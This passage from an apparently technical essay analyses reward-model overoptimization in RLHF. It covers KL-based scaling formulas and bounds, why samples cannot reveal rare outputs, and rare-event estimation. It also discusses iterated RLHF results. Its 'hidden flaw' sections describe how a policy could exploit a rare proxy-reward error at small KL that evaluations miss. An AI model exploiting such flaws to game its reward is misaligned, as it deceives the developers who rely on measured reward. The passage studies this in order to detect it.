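| Gold gain returns to zero | 5 | 25 | About 200 billion |
| Formula contradicts the gold bound | 12.1 | 146 | About 5 × 10⁶³ |

No best-of-n experiment could reach the point where the formula contradicts the bound. At that point, the formula puts the average gold reward 17 standard deviations below its starting value, so other limits would almost certainly apply first. For example, if no response had a gold reward more than 4 standard deviations below the mean, the formula would have to fail by d = 7.6, or a KL divergence of 58 nats.

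The bound on the gap gives an earlier limit. Suppose the proxy error is also sub-Gaussian with σ = 1, and the proxy reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. At these distances the proxy gain is then about 1.38d. Subtracting the gold gain, d − 0.2d², leaves a gap of 0.38d + 0.2d². The gap exceeds the bound, √2·d, at about d = 5.2, or 27 nats, soon after the gold gain returns to zero. Beyond that point, either the gold curve must fall more slowly than the formula predicts, or the error must have a σ larger than 1. Best-of-n would need about a trillion samples to get that far, so even this limit is out of reach.

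The reinforcement learning formula can stay within the gold bound for much longer. With α = 0.6, β = 0.2 and σ = 1, the gold gain it predicts returns to zero only at about 400 nats. The formula violates the bound on gold gain only below 0.0003 nats and the bound on gold loss only above 560 million nats. The lower limit matters more when α is close to √2·σ. With α = 1.3 and β = 0.3, the formula violates the bound on gold gain below 0.47 nats, where an early training checkpoint could fall.

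These distances are only outer limits. A formula can be badly wrong at values of K well below those where it contradicts the bound, and if the optimizer changes, it can be wrong even at a K that researchers have already tested.

### What a sample can't show

If a kind of response has reference probability 1/n, a sample of n responses contains at least one example 63% of the time. If it is a hundred times rarer, the chance is about 1%. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that the observed frequency of events much rarer than 1/n is almost always zero, so it can't be used to distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

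A policy with a KL divergence of K nats from the reference policy can put all its probability on responses whose total reference probability is e^(−K). At 10 nats, a sample of 60,000 responses from the reference policy would usually include some of these. At 50 nats, which PPO runs often exceed, they make up about 1 in 5 × 10²¹ responses, so no sample from the reference policy could show what such a policy might produce.

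Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved a formal version of this limit in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*. Importance sampling estimates an average under one distribution using samples from another, weighting each sample by the ratio of its probabilities under the two distributions. A developer could use it to estimate an optimized policy's mean gold reward from reference responses. The paper shows that roughly e^K samples are necessary and sufficient for an accurate estimate, provided that the log of the probability ratio is usually close to its average, K. At 8 nats that is about 3,000 samples, although the theorem's error guarantee requires considerably more.

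The condition on the log ratio is necessary because, without it, a policy can have a small K and still depend on responses that no feasible sample would contain.

### A hidden flaw

Suppose the proxy error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, except that one rare kind of response has an error of 100. The reference policy produces such a response with probability e^(−30), or about 1 in 10 trillion. A sample of 60,000 responses has less than one chance in 100 million of containing one. These responses also have almost no effect on the error's standard deviation, so a developer would estimate σ = 1.

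Now consider a policy that gives the flawed response a probability of 10% and scales all the others down equally. Its KL divergence is

K = 0.1 × log(0.1/e^(−30)) + 0.9 × log 0.9 ≈ 2.7 nats.

The mean error rises by 0.1 × 100 = 10. With σ = 1, the bound would limit the rise to √(2 × 2.7), or about 2.3.

| Policy | K (nats) | Probability of the flawed response | Rise in mean error | Ceiling with σ = 1 |
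|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-38, selecting for error | 2.7 | 4 × 10⁻¹² | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Best-of-60,000, selecting for error | 10.0 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Flawed response 10% of the time | 2.7 | 0.1 | 10 | 2.3 |

The theorem still holds, because the error's true σ is about 13, which gives a ceiling of about 30. The developer's estimate of σ was wrong, and no amount of best-of-n data up to n = 60,000 would have corrected it.

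The fitted gold curve fails too. At 2.7 nats, the earlier curve with α = 0.8 and β = 0.2 predicts a gold gain of 0.77, but if the flawed response has a gold reward of −5, the policy's gold gain is −0.5. This K is well inside the range where the best-of-n formula fitted, so a curve can fail for another optimizer without any extrapolation in d. Gao and colleagues note more generally that small, well-targeted changes could alter a policy's behaviour substantially within a small KL budget.

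K stays small here because it averages logarithms. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that, in importance sampling, averaging the log of the weights dampens the influence of rare, very large ones. The flawed response has become about a trillion times more likely, but its log ratio is only 27.7 and has a weight of only a tenth in the average. A developer would need around 10 trillion samples to see the flaw once, but someone who applied the e^K rule carelessly would conclude that about 15 are enough to estimate this policy's mean error.

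The chi-squared divergence, which averages squared ratios, is about 10¹¹ for this policy but at most 30,000 for best-of-60,000. Developers could therefore use a measure like this alongside K to detect that an optimizer has left the tested range even though K hasn't changed, as long as they can estimate the measure from the optimized policy's own responses.

### Would an optimizer find the flaw?

A harmful policy at a small K matters in practice only if training can reach it. If the proxy gives the high score only to the complete flawed response, PPO is initially about as unlikely to sample that response as best-of-n is.

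The outcome changes if the proxy rewards partial progress. Suppose the flawed response contains ten unusual tokens, each of which has a reference probability of about 5% and raises the proxy reward. Responses with one or two of these tokens are common, so training can make them more frequent until responses with three or four appear, and so on. Best-of-n can't build on its earlier selections in this way. The reward was also gradual in the PPO experiment by Kwa and colleagues, where responses filled up with the word "the".

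Nobody has shown that ordinary reward models contain a flaw as large as the one in the example. Kwa and colleagues didn't find one when they searched the Starling reward model, but they searched only that model and could have missed higher-scoring sequences.

Exact exponential tilting, if it could be computed, would produce the flawed response without any search. Tilting towards the error with λ = 0.3 would normally give a KL divergence of only 0.045 nats. With the flaw present, the weight e^(0.3 × 100) cancels the flawed response's probability of e^(−30), so the tilted policy returns that response about half the time.

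In practice, researchers tilt a finite sample. Aouad and colleagues presented the agreement between best-of-N and tilting as evidence that their scaling law is robust to the optimization method, but both methods used the same 8,192 responses per prompt, so neither could select a response that the other couldn't. Using 128 prompts helps somewhat, because a flaw shared by every prompt would probably appear among the million total responses if its probability were above about 3 in a million. The flaw in the example is about 30 million times rarer than that.

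Theory partly justifies using best-of-n as a substitute for other methods. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that, in a simplified setting, best-of-n approaches the policy with the highest reward for its KL as responses get longer. This requires the number of samples to grow exponentially with response length, whereas experiments use a fixed number. The theorem also concerns typical behaviour, and the paper only conjectures that best-of-n matches that policy on atypical responses, which would include those with a hidden flaw.

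### Estimating rarer events

Some methods can estimate probabilities well below 1/n. Wu and Hilton tested several on transformers with one, two and four layers, estimating how often random inputs would make a chosen token the model's top prediction. They limited each method to 65,536 model calls and used about 4 billion random samples to measure the true probabilities, which lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the token and then corrects for the bias this introduces, generally did best. Fitting a distribution to the model's internal activations and extrapolating its tail also beat plain sampling.

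*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies the same range and splits a rare event into less rare ones. It estimates the chance of reaching each score level from the one before, then multiplies these chances. A developer could in principle do this with the proxy reward. With thirteen levels, each with a one-in-ten chance of being reached from the one before, the top level would be about as rare as the hidden flaw.

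Both importance sampling and splitting need something to guide them, so they are likely to miss the flaw if no intermediate score leads towards it. By the same reasoning, PPO is likely to miss it too, so these methods are most informative about the flaws that gradual training could exploit.

Statistical extrapolation needs no search, but it assumes that the unseen part of the tail continues the visible part. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, to forecast the worst cases among up to a thousand times more queries than they had tested. They did this by extending a straight line through the ten highest scores. The forecasts were often accurate, but Jones and colleagues caution that they depend on which queries are in the test set, which may be too small to capture the extreme tail. This method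 would miss an isolated error of 100, because the ordinary errors contain no information about it.

### Extrapolating to repeated training

The reinforcement learning formula supports one more extrapolation, from one round of training to many. As described earlier, splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a retrained proxy for each, should raise the final gold reward by

β·d·log k.

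In the earlier example with α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, four rounds covering a total distance of 7.4 would add 2.0 to the single-round gain of 1.5.

The prediction assumes that the coefficients stay constant and that distances add across rounds, the second of which Gao and colleagues inferred from how K grew during training. The prediction must fail once the rounds become too short, because the sub-Gaussian bound requires each round to cover a distance of at least exp[(α − √2·σ)/β]. This minimum is 0.017 in this example with σ = 1, so the formula can't hold beyond about 430 rounds.

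Real training departed from the formula much sooner. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* studied four rounds of training with a 410-million-parameter policy, proxies of 70 and 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. After one round, the gold score fell below zero beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth round, gold scores for policies restarted from the original model stayed above zero even at high K.

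Continuing each round from the previous policy, as the formula assumes, worked worst. The policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its mean gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth, although the formula predicts a new initial improvement in each round. Starting each round partway between the previous round's initial and final weights worked better, but the most overoptimized runs still did not recover.

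These rounds were long, at 6,000 PPO steps each, so the experiment doesn't rule out the predicted benefit for rounds that stop before the gold reward peaks. It is evidence against constant coefficients in rounds that continue past the peak. The proxies improved between rounds, most of all when the researchers trained them on the comparisons from every round so far, and this improvement should also have lowered β.

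The average scores did not capture all of the remaining error. The researchers also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, after giving both the same mean and variance. The two distributions became more alike as training began to move the policy away from its starting point, but at high K they diverged again. This happened in every round, including the later ones, where the average proxy and gold rewards had moved closer together.
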